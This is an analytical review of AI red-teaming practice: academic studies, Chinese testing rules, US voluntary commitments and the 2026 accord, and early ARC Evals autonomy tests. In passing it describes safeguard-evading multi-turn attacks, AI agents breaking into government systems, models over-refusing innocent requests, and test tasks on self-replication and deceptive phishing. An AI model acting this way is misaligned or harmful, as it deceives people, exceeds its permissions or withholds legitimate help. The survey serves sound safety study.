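Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises that developers or organisers had described publicly. They included tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, as well as the DEF CON contest. Two of them lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers and convention-goers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some of the early work that developers called red-teaming was closer to open-ended exploration of what a model could do. The developers also differed in what they disclosed, and specific harmful replies were published for only three of the six exercises.

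Research papers varied just as widely. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 of them by method and found that only 20 relied on people alone to write the attacks and judge the replies. Another 42 added AI to this process, and the rest used automated searches or attacked a particular component of the system. Most (69) dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that almost everyone would condemn, such as leaking private information.

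Feffer and colleagues think this balance is wrong, partly because efforts to prevent disputed harms have led models to refuse innocent requests. That is a fair criticism of clumsy safeguards, but there can be good reason to test for hate speech even when people disagree about exactly what it is.

Official definitions did little to narrow the meaning of red-teaming. The executive order defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, with examples ranging from discriminatory output to misuse. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, addressed to the US standards agency, defines it to include probing for harmful abilities, harmful output and threats to infrastructure, and allows the testers to be company staff, outsiders or AI models. Definitions this broad make red-teaming easy to adopt, since most developers already do something that fits. They also let a developer truthfully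 claim to red-team its models while telling the public very little. Even companies experienced in red-teaming asked the agency for clearer guidance.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke harmful replies. Many had started after ChatGPT's release, some because they saw users posting online about getting around its safeguards. Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search through an almost endless space of possible prompts, and judged success by how many attacks worked and how varied the attacks were. The other two, who had a background in language processing, treated it as detecting harmful content and compared results with labels fixed beforehand.

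Both approaches differ from imagining a particular enemy. Nineteen interviewees studied only single exchanges, although a chatbot that first refuses a dangerous request may comply later in the conversation. They seldom considered whom a reply might harm, such as a child or an elderly person. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft both report relying on such experts.

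Reusing a dataset saves time, but it also means adopting its creators' idea of harm. One interviewee used a classifier based on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and said the project had inherited that dataset's definition of toxicity, which dates from 2021 and had already shaped DeepMind's experiment. Another interviewee removed 100 prompts about copyright from a popular dataset after disagreeing with how its creators had labelled them, but most people in the study rarely questioned the definitions they had borrowed. A third interviewee found that a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same few in different words.

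These interviews are less informative about the red teams inside companies. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found their participants through public datasets and papers, and 15 of the 22 were doctoral students. Only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to take part. Bullwinkel and colleagues, on Microsoft's red team, distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, in which developers run a standard set of questions to measure harms they already know about. By that distinction, some of the work described in the interviews is not red-teaming, because running another person's dataset on a new model is benchmarking, however hostile the questions are.

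### Is red-teaming for show?

Feffer and colleagues argue that when companies and officials offer red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI, it comes close to "security theater", which looks protective but does little to protect anyone. All six exercises they examined uncovered harmful or risky behaviour, yet none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers proposed or made fixes, but often published too little for outsiders to tell whether the fixes worked. Feffer and colleagues also suspect that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of its conflicts of interest, while outside testers who would recommend it have no power to enforce it.

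Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue more generally that red-teaming cannot guarantee safety, for the same reason that testing cannot prove ordinary software correct. Each yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of routes through it, so 30 decisions can create more than a billion routes. Testers try a sample and have to guess about the rest. A chatbot can receive far more inputs than that, and hostile users will look for the ones testers missed. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the public and regulators came to accept developers' safety claims because of the routine of testing and repair, not because the tools could deliver what was promised.

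Red-teamers concede much of this. Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming is no "panacea", that its findings go out of date when a model changes, and that fewer people will be able to judge models' answers as models become more capable. They also want someone outside the developer to set thresholds for the risks that testers find. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that securing AI will never be complete. They see the aim as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, which a red team can help do without finding every flaw.

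That is a good reply to Spelda and Stritecky's argument about guarantees. Banks can't test every path through their software either, but they are right to look for vulnerabilities in it. The argument is still a good objection to any developer that cites red-teaming as proof that a model is safe.

The absence of cancelled releases is also weaker evidence than it seems. Feffer and colleagues found their six cases by searching public reports and news stories, and a developer that abandoned a model after a bad result might never have published a report. Red-teaming can also be useful without leading to a cancellation. OpenAI strengthened DALL-E 2's safeguards because of what its testers found, and the owners of Microsoft's video service closed a security hole. Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had apparently missed, and they accept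 that companies may use it effectively in private.

Outsiders have to rely on developers' own accounts of their red-teaming, and developers choose which successes to describe. Anthropic published its crowdworkers' attacks in 2022 but withheld the specifics of its national-security tests in 2023 because they were too sensitive. That was a sensible precaution, but withholding details could also conceal a poor test. Independent researchers can't always run their own checks. An interviewee in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study said that OpenAI had cut off their laboratory's access to its models because testing for harmful replies had broken the company's terms of use.

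Some of the missing information would be of little use to an attacker. Feffer and colleagues recommend that developers report what an exercise cost, whether it met goals set beforehand, what they did about the findings, and which important risks they knowingly left untested.

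## Red-teaming under regulation in Chinese companies

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China has to test the chatbot's answers against an official list of risks and reach fixed pass marks. It has less choice than developers had under the 2023 US executive order, which defined red-teaming so broadly that they could largely decide for themselves what to test. Interviews with testers suggest that companies can work under rules like China's and still resent or ignore what their red teams find.

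### What a company must do to pass

The demand for testing comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public, and exempt organisations that only develop it or use it themselves. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", prevent discrimination and respect other people's privacy, reputation and intellectual property. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The authorities can warn a provider that breaks the rules or order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases they can suspend the service.

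The numbers come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published in February 2024 by TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern banned content, such as incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest include commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) made a revised version a national standard from 1 November 2025 and kept the main figures.

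| What the company tests | Questions it needs | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None | 4,000 items by hand, 10% of the data by program | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by program |
| The model's answers | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 by hand, 1,000 by program | 90% free of every risk |
| Refusal of forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

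The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week. It should update the questions every month.

A company preparing a chatbot has its staff write the 3,000 questions, put 1,000 of the general ones to the model and read the answers. At least 900 answers must contain none of the 31 risks. A program marks a further sample of 1,000 to the same standard. Staff then ask 300 questions that the model should refuse, such as requests for propaganda inciting ethnic hatred, and it must refuse at least 285. Finally, they ask 300 permitted questions, of which it may refuse no more than 15. These cover China's political system, history and national heroes as well as topics like gender and health, so the company cannot pass by making the model avoid every delicate subject. Feffer and colleagues had complained that safety work leads models to refuse innocent requests,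 which this last test would detect.

A model can pass and still have a serious weakness, because the 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks together. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism, the minimum allowed, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The model could answer all 25 with terrorist propaganda, fail 75 other questions and still pass. The company also writes its own questions, so it can make them easy. Most of this exam is benchmarking rather than red-teaming, by the distinction Microsoft's red team draws.

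Still, the rules give these tests a pass mark and people responsible for them, which fairness tests often lacked. Under TC260's 2024 text, a company can assess its model in-house or hire an outside agency, and it submits the assessment with its filing. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality sign an in-house assessment. The company may report that it fails a requirement if it explains the failure and how it plans to comply. After an important update, it must reassess the model.

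Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which are tested under the 2025 standard, also helped to draft it. They know what is practical, but they also benefit from a standard that they can easily meet. In an introductory note, the standard's English translators at Georgetown University write that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in Chinese AI.

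### Testing after the product is finished

Ren and colleagues give the closest view of how Chinese testers work, based on interviews with 17 people. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and most of the study's counts refer to the other 15. Six of these worked at technology companies as testers, engineers or managers, five did research at universities, two worked for firms that test other companies' systems, and two worked on government projects. The participants' average age was 26, and most were new to the work. The study appeared in November 2025, the month the national standard took effect, so the participants were describing work under the earlier rules.

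Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the system, and four described testing just before release. By then a serious finding means expensive rework and perhaps a missed launch, so product teams have good reason to resist it. One outsourced tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the engineers defending the system win, to avoid a lot of trouble later.

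Another outsourced tester worked on AI software for weather forecasting. His team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The team also generated fake disaster reports with entertaining touches, which managers at first thought might help promote the product on social media. Once the managers understood what the attack meant, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not fix it.

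A third tester worked on an app that lets people try on clothes and make-up virtually. Its early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, which put the company under heavy pressure. A running joke was that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. But stopping the tests would not have solved the company's problem, because it still needed Apple's approval to launch in the App Store.

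Red teams were also small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior defending engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The imbalance in numbers is partly reasonable, since an attacker needs to find only one hole while defenders must close them all, but testers said being outnumbered made it harder to press their findings. Junior employees are also in a weak position to tell senior colleagues that their design is wrong.

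The work can also distress testers. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at violent or sexual material. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that after men complained or left, managers gradually gave all the tests for AI-generated pornography to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to resign. Companies that rely on people to tolerate distressing work may struggle to keep experienced testers.

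Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, starting while the design is still easy to change. Late tests are still needed because some faults appear only in the finished product.

### Aiming for second worst

Companies also limited what testers looked for. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. At a social media company, a model wrote comments beneath users' posts, and four people split up a keyword list to check its output. One of the four said their discussions never went beyond the assigned words.

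A keyword list is a sensible way to catch banned phrases, but it misses harmful answers that use ordinary words. A product manager at an education company wanted testers to look for answers that might mislead schoolchildren, which he called "not good" rather than "harmful", and a keyword list would miss most of them.

The engineer at the e-commerce company was the most candid about her employer's aims. She said that safety violations were common in the industry and that regulators were unlikely to single her company out. The company did not want to be the least compliant, but it was content to be the "second least", because being the safest would make the product worse for customers. This is a less ambitious goal than meeting the minimum requirements, because a company that only wants to do better than the worst offender can ignore the fixed official pass marks as long as regulators punish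 only the worst.

Ren and colleagues call this pattern, a form of decoupling, "organizational mediocracy". Their evidence that companies aim so low is mainly this engineer's account and the two about keywords. Others described more care. When a test user of one company's AI therapist showed signs of distress, staff arranged for a human counsellor to follow up, which they considered a duty to people who were helping them. University researchers took their findings directly to regulators, whereas companies tried to avoid regulators' attention.

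### Testers who know the defences too well

A red team can also miss problems because it works too closely with the defenders. One university researcher said that testers who know how engineers trained a model look for faults in that training process, so they attack where the defenders expect and try fewer original ideas.

The opposite instruction also caused trouble. On the government chatbot, a manager told testers to use their imaginations and skip any attack already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed it. This encourages new ideas, but a team that tests only new attacks would never find out whether the documented ones still worked.

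Bringing in experts helped only partly. The company with the AI therapist consulted psychologists, who recommended standard questionnaires. Patients fill these in for human therapists without difficulty, but users often found them confusing or irritating from a chatbot, so the company shortened them. Another firm added particularly aggressive users to its team of professional testers. This probably offsets the testers' familiarity with the system better than consulting experts does, because these users have not learned how the defences are supposed to work.

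### Why most testers did without automated tools

Testers had thousands of questions to ask and mark, which automation could have helped with. Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on the ones available, complaining that they performed poorly, misjudged content or did not suit their work. The tester at the social media company said that people still had to review much of the harmful content, because recognising it often takes human judgement. Microsoft's red team could build a toolkit around its own operations, whereas a small Chinese team using somebody else's tool would have had to adapt it first.

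One outsourced tester used AI in a more limited way. He needed a lot of convincing misinformation to test a model, but the false stories he collected from the web were mostly poor, so he took one good example and had ChatGPT write many versions of it. He showed his colleagues the method and they all began using it. According to him, the red team then began to lead the exercises, which the defenders had dominated until then.

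This is a small case of the diffusion that Rogers described. The method solved a problem the team already had, took only minutes to try, and came from a colleague. It also let the testers decide what to attack. But it spread only within one team, and there is no sign that it stayed in use after its inventor left or reached another company.

### What the interviews can support

A sample this small can show that something happens, but not how often. At least one manager wanted the defenders to win, and at least one company was content to be second worst. The figure of 11 out of 15 is weak evidence about Chinese testers in general, especially as a third of the 15 were university researchers. The participants' inexperience also affects what they can report. Junior testers can describe pressure from above because they feel it, but they are less likely to know why a manager stopped an exercise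 or whether engineers fixed the fault six months later.

Little in the findings on late testing seems specific to China, since Ali and colleagues heard much the same about launch dates and late consultation from responsible-AI staff. Government lists of political terms are clearly more specific to China. The wish to be second worst could arise wherever regulators act only against the worst offenders. Ren and colleagues had no comparison group abroad, so they cannot separate the effect of Chinese regulation from that of commercial pressure.

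The interviewees mostly tested products such as shopping, education and weather services, and described no tests of whether models could help with biological weapons or escape human control. Their accounts are therefore weak evidence about whether China's leading developers run dangerous-capability evaluations.

### Tests for severe risks

The official exam does little to encourage such evaluations. In its 2024 text, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for these risks. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, reported in *AI Safety in China #21* that the final national standards of 2025 still concentrated on current harms. Official guidance has moved faster than the exam to address catastrophic risks. China's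 AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in 2025, covers them more than the first version did, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank.

Research organisations began testing Chinese models for severe risks before most developers reported doing so. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab assessed models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached red in any area, and none reached yellow for hacking. A second edition (2026) included models from ByteDance and Tencent. Both were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the laboratory could test them without the developers' help. Their inclusion is therefore not evidence that ByteDance or Tencent runs such tests itself.

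Concordia AI has tracked models from 15 developers worldwide since 2025, according to its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. By August 2026, *AI Safety in China* was reporting that Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT, a state-backed testing institute, also added severe risks to its safety benchmark. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the institute inviting companies to register for its tests, a much weaker demand than the compulsory content exam.

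Among developers, Z.ai offers the clearest evidence of change. Under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, it helped draft the 2024 content rules. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Delay matters more for an open-weight model than for a chatbot on a company's own servers, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and used the two weeks for safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

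eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. That makes it an important but limited precedent. Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance, so it is unclear whether any result would have led it to withhold the weights for longer. Z.ai was also advertising the model's hacking ability, and a warning that a product is dangerously capable can also serve as publicity.

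Evidence from other leading developers is thinner. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that Kimi, a model family from Moonshot AI, had new restrictions on cyber offence. ByteDance set up an AI data and safety department, but the duties listed in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) are mostly collecting, cleaning and generating training data. DeepSeek, which helped to draft the national content standard, received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), as did xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. The grade covers much more than testing, but it suggests that work on the national standard does not necessarily lead to strong safety practices more broadly.

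After a conference in Shanghai in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) also wrote, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, while regulators still care mainly about content. Loss of human control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Several people told them that US limits on chip exports leave developers with less computing power for testing. The claim is plausible, though Chinese companies have an interest in making it. The e-commerce engineer in Ren and colleagues' study had likewise said that companies trying to catch up, unlike Microsoft or Baidu, cared about security only enough to avoid mistakes.

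Z.ai's announcement came about a month after that conference, so these impressions may already be somewhat out of date. In November 2026, Z.ai staff and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Five of its eight contributors work at Concordia AI, which had also written a framework with Shanghai AI Lab the year before. Severe-risk testing in China therefore seems to be spreading partly through one small organisation, much as DiMaggio and Powell would expect of a new profession. Much of the evidence for this spread also comes from Concordia AI.

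## Public pledges to red-team and what companies did afterwards

China requires companies to test public chatbots before launch. The US government instead asked AI developers to promise to test their models, and left most of the details to them. Sixteen companies made that promise to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Researchers later looked for public evidence that the companies had kept it, and found enough for some but very little for others.

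### What the companies promised

President Biden announced the first pledges in July 2023, from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented them as one step and said the administration was also preparing an executive order and seeking legislation. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, after introducing Apple Intelligence. The companies intended to keep their pledges until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

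Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, reproduce the wording. Red-teaming came first among eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models internally and to develop a "detailed" programme of red-teaming, drawing on independent experts, for every major new model that the commitments covered. They would give significant attention to five kinds of risk:

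- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- hacking, including finding and exploiting security flaws
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including physical equipment
- a model's ability to copy itself
- harm to society, such as bias and discrimination

The list was specific, but the rest of the promise was loose. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company well behind the leaders could have kept releasing new models without the commitment ever applying. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version specified how much testing to do or what results should delay a release.

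### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of them about red-teaming. The first required internal red-teaming to cover misuse, harm to society and threats to national security. The second required external red-teaming to be an organised exercise, so a standing bug bounty did not count. The third required a company's tests to cover every risk on the list.

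A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. The rule was demanding because the companies had promised to publish reports on their models but not to document how they kept their other commitments.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and recorded a source and a quotation for each of the 480 decisions. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. That level of agreement is only moderate, because two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

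The companies averaged 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The table gives the red-teaming results and shows which companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, at the end of 2024.

| Company | Forum member | Internal red-teaming | Outside red-teaming | Every named risk | Score on all 30 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 83% |
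| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 77% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No | 73% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | 67% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| IBM | No | No | No | No | 53% |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| Salesforce | No | No | No | No | 50% |
| Palantir | No | No | No | No | 47% |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes | No | 43% |
| Scale AI | No | No | Yes | No | 40% |
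| Adobe | No | No | No | No | 37% |
| Inflection | No | No | No | No | 37% |
| Stability AI | No | No | Yes | No | 37% |
| Apple | No | No | No | No | 13% |

The study also gives a lower total, 36.7%, for both Palantir and Scale AI, but only the higher figures fit its averages.

The overall scores overstate how well some companies did. Companies whose main models produce no sound or images automatically received all four points for watermarking such content. Palantir also received three points for protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because the researchers did not consider it a developer of leading models. Half of Palantir's 14 points were therefore automatic. On red-teaming alone, the sixteen companies averaged 35%.

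### What the red-teaming scores measure

A "no" in the table means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence, not that the company did no testing. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but received no points because it had not explained which risks the internal exercises covered or how it had organised the external ones. Of the nine companies without a point for internal red-teaming, six had described some red-teaming of their own models but left out such details. Scale AI red-teamed other developers' models as a business but described no red-teaming of its own models. The researchers found nothing relevant for only Cohere and Palantir.

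IBM earned a point for publishing the results of adversarial tests, which only five companies did, but none for red-teaming. It had recruited staff volunteers and hired another firm to attack its models, but did not show that the volunteers covered the required risks or explain how the other firm worked.

Some of the study's "yes" scores were also generous. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their points for outside red-teaming solely by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a contest held at DEF CON in August 2023. Its brief public sessions fell well short of the detailed programme that the commitment described. The contest also took place the month before the four companies signed, so although they may have joined it with the pledge in mind, it is poor evidence of what they did afterwards. It could not have tested the newer models that the study was scoring,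 such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for covering every named risk. Google had described no tests of tool use, Microsoft's toolkit did not cover self-replication, and Amazon and Meta had shown no tests of either. Nvidia had shown too little testing for weapons and hacking risks. Companies seem to have been slowest to document tests for the risks furthest from ordinary product safety.

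The difference between Anthropic and Google may be smaller than their scores suggest. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic its point for red-teaming on national security, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on trust and safety. They do not mention tool use, the gap for which they denied Google the point.

The study cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did, because nobody had scored them before July 2023. Microsoft, DeepMind (now part of Google's AI division), Anthropic and OpenAI were all red-teaming before the pledge. The White House may have written down what these companies already did and asked others to follow. That could still have spread the practice, but by the end of 2024 few of the later signers had documented the kind of red-teaming they had promised.

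In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signers how they had kept their promises, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found that the companies had taken steps on red-teaming and watermarking but had made less progress on sharing information and public reporting. Her findings roughly match the scores for those seven companies, though both rest largely on what the companies said about themselves.

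### Does the Frontier Model Forum spread testing?

The Forum's six members took the top six places in the study, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The gap was wider on red-teaming, where members earned 12 of 18 possible points and the others earned 5 of 30. Four of those five points came from the DEF CON contest.

In July 2023, the month of the first White House pledge, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit association that works on safety practices for the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum shares testing methods mainly through technical reports and exchanges of information between members. The reports, prepared in consultation with members, explain how a developer can put a safety framework into effect. They are intended partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, including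 the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Members can also exchange information about risks that would be dangerous to publish. For example, if one company discovers a new way round its model's safeguards, it could warn the others, which could then add the attack to their own tests.

Testing could plausibly spread this way, through the kind of professional ties that DiMaggio and Powell described. But anyone can read the published reports, including staff at Adobe or IBM. Any advantage that only members get must therefore come from writing the reports together or from the confidential exchange, and outsiders can see little of either.

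The timing is only weak evidence that the Forum influenced its members' red-teaming. All four founders were red-teaming before it existed, so it cannot have introduced them to the practice, although it may have improved their methods. Amazon and Meta had been members for less than eight months at the study's cutoff date for evidence. They each scored 67%, while the founders averaged 78%. Membership might raise scores over time, or the companies most committed to testing might have been the ones that founded the Forum.

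A better explanation for most of the gap is that the companies with reasons to join also had reasons to test. The members all build highly capable general-purpose models, and a company that makes such a model has more reason than a seller of customer-management software to ask whether its model could copy itself. Wang and colleagues point out that some commitments made little sense for some signers. Size alone does not explain the gap, since Apple came last and Anthropic, a far smaller company than IBM, came second.

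They also found that companies in the first round of signing averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% in the second, and suspect that the early signers' existing practices fitted the commitments better. This is hardly separate evidence, however, because the first round consisted of the six companies that later made up the Forum, plus Inflection. Inflection, which never joined the Forum, scored 37%. Its score could be lower because it wasn't a member, but it could equally be lower because it was a smaller company with less to spend on testing and documentation.

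Members also publish more, which matters in a study based on published evidence. They earned 81% of the points for public reporting, compared with 54% for the other companies. But IBM and Nvidia did as well on public reporting as Google and Amazon, and IBM still got no points for red-teaming. To earn those points, companies had to publish who had tested the model and for which risks. Forum members may know better than others what to include in such a description, in which case the Forum may have spread good reporting more than good testing.

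The scoring automatically gave member companies two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Leaving out these two indicators for every company narrows the gap from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so they explain little of it.

The Forum's contribution therefore remains unproven. Better evidence would come from internal records showing which tests Amazon and Meta ran before and after they joined, and where they learned the methods. If both companies had added tests for self-replication soon after joining, and had copied them from other members, the case that the Forum contributed would be much stronger.

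### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a new set of voluntary promises. The one-page document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

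The accord followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) mentions an attack by OpenAI agents on an Australian government website. An election was also approaching, and more than seven in ten voters told pollsters they preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI.

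The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. It describes four layers of control for each company that trains and deploys leading models:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether they follow human intentions and values, during training and after release. It pays attention to areas like hacking, biology and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
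2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of the four layers mentions red-teaming. A company could red-team its models as part of the first layer, but it could also rely on standard tests or on software that monitors them. The list of named risks no longer includes self-replication, radiological weapons or discrimination, but it now includes unintended hacking, which had just caused public alarm. The phrase "areas like" leaves room for other risks, but a company could stop testing for bias without breaking this promise.

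In 2023 the companies promised to involve independent experts in attacking their models. The 2026 auditor also has a different job, which is to check whether the company's controls work. That might mean attacking a model or only inspecting records and procedures. An inspection of records could easily miss that testing has become a formality.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and open to public checking. The accord does best on the second point. It applies to developers of leading models, so it does not commit a company like Palantir to protecting models it does not build. But some companies that belong in the accord are missing. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing.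 Both companies had made the 2023 commitments, which remained in place after the government rescinded Biden's executive order. The accord was a new promise to the White House for xAI, which had not signed in 2023.

The accord is precise in some places and vague in others. A researcher could establish fairly easily whether a company has an outside auditor and a board committee, whereas Wang and colleagues struggled to decide what counted as "empowering" a safety team. But the accord doesn't define the "robust" controls it calls for, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies no common testing method. The accord also sets no pass mark, so the auditor could find that the controls work as intended even if the company never intended them to stop a release. It is also uncertain how firm the promise is. Eastland points out that the accord says companies "should" put the four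 layers in place, although the text also describes the signers as committed to doing so.

The public's ability to check whether companies keep their pledges has improved least. The outside auditor and board committee are an advance on the 2023 commitments, which gave nobody the task of checking compliance, but both report inside the company. Business Today's *Trump’s AI push* explains that companies may choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the accord contains no penalties or auditing standards. Anyone who repeated Wang and colleagues' study in 2028 would still depend on what the companies chose to disclose, and might again be unable to tell a company that ran good tests without disclosing them from one that ran none.

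Trump called the accord "morally binding". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that he also spoke of appointing someone to oversee it and a committee of about ten people to monitor the whole effort. An active committee with access to the auditors' reports could provide some of the missing checks. Trump did not explain at the time how the committee would work or what it could demand from the companies.

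AP also found that the signers were already doing, or had already promised to do, some of what they agreed to in the accord. The accord may change little for those companies, just as the 2023 pledge probably changed little for developers that already had red teams. It could matter more for a company with weaker practices, since its customers, investors or staff can now ask who its auditor is.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, much as the Forum already does. Four of the six signers were Forum members at the end of 2024. These meetings could settle much of what the accord leaves open, such as how many attempts a model should get in a hacking test and which results an auditor must see. They would also let companies write the standards for judging their own work, and the slowest member might resist anything expensive. The accord notes that its measures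 may later be turned into law by the government. If that happens, the companies' private agreements could become the starting point for the legal requirements.

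## Dangerous-capability tests: from one evaluator's trial to company policy and law

The risks named in the 2023 White House pledge included a model copying itself. An outside team had begun testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic for this ability months earlier. By 2026, twelve developers had published policies promising tests for dangerous capabilities, and California could fine large developers for breaking their own policies.

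### A trial of GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals, then part of the Alignment Research Center and now called METR, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model was probably not yet able to replicate and gather resources on its own. ARC Evals had public partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and saw its work as a pilot for tests that developers would need later.

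In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe 12 tasks they wrote to help judge whether a model could earn money, spend it on computing power, install copies of itself there and change its approach when a plan failed. Each task was easier than doing all of this unaided in the real world. A model capable of the whole feat should therefore manage most of the tasks, and one that failed most of them was probably a long way from it. The easiest task was to find a password in a computer's files. One of the hardest was to use a deceptive email to get login details from a student who had agreed to take part.

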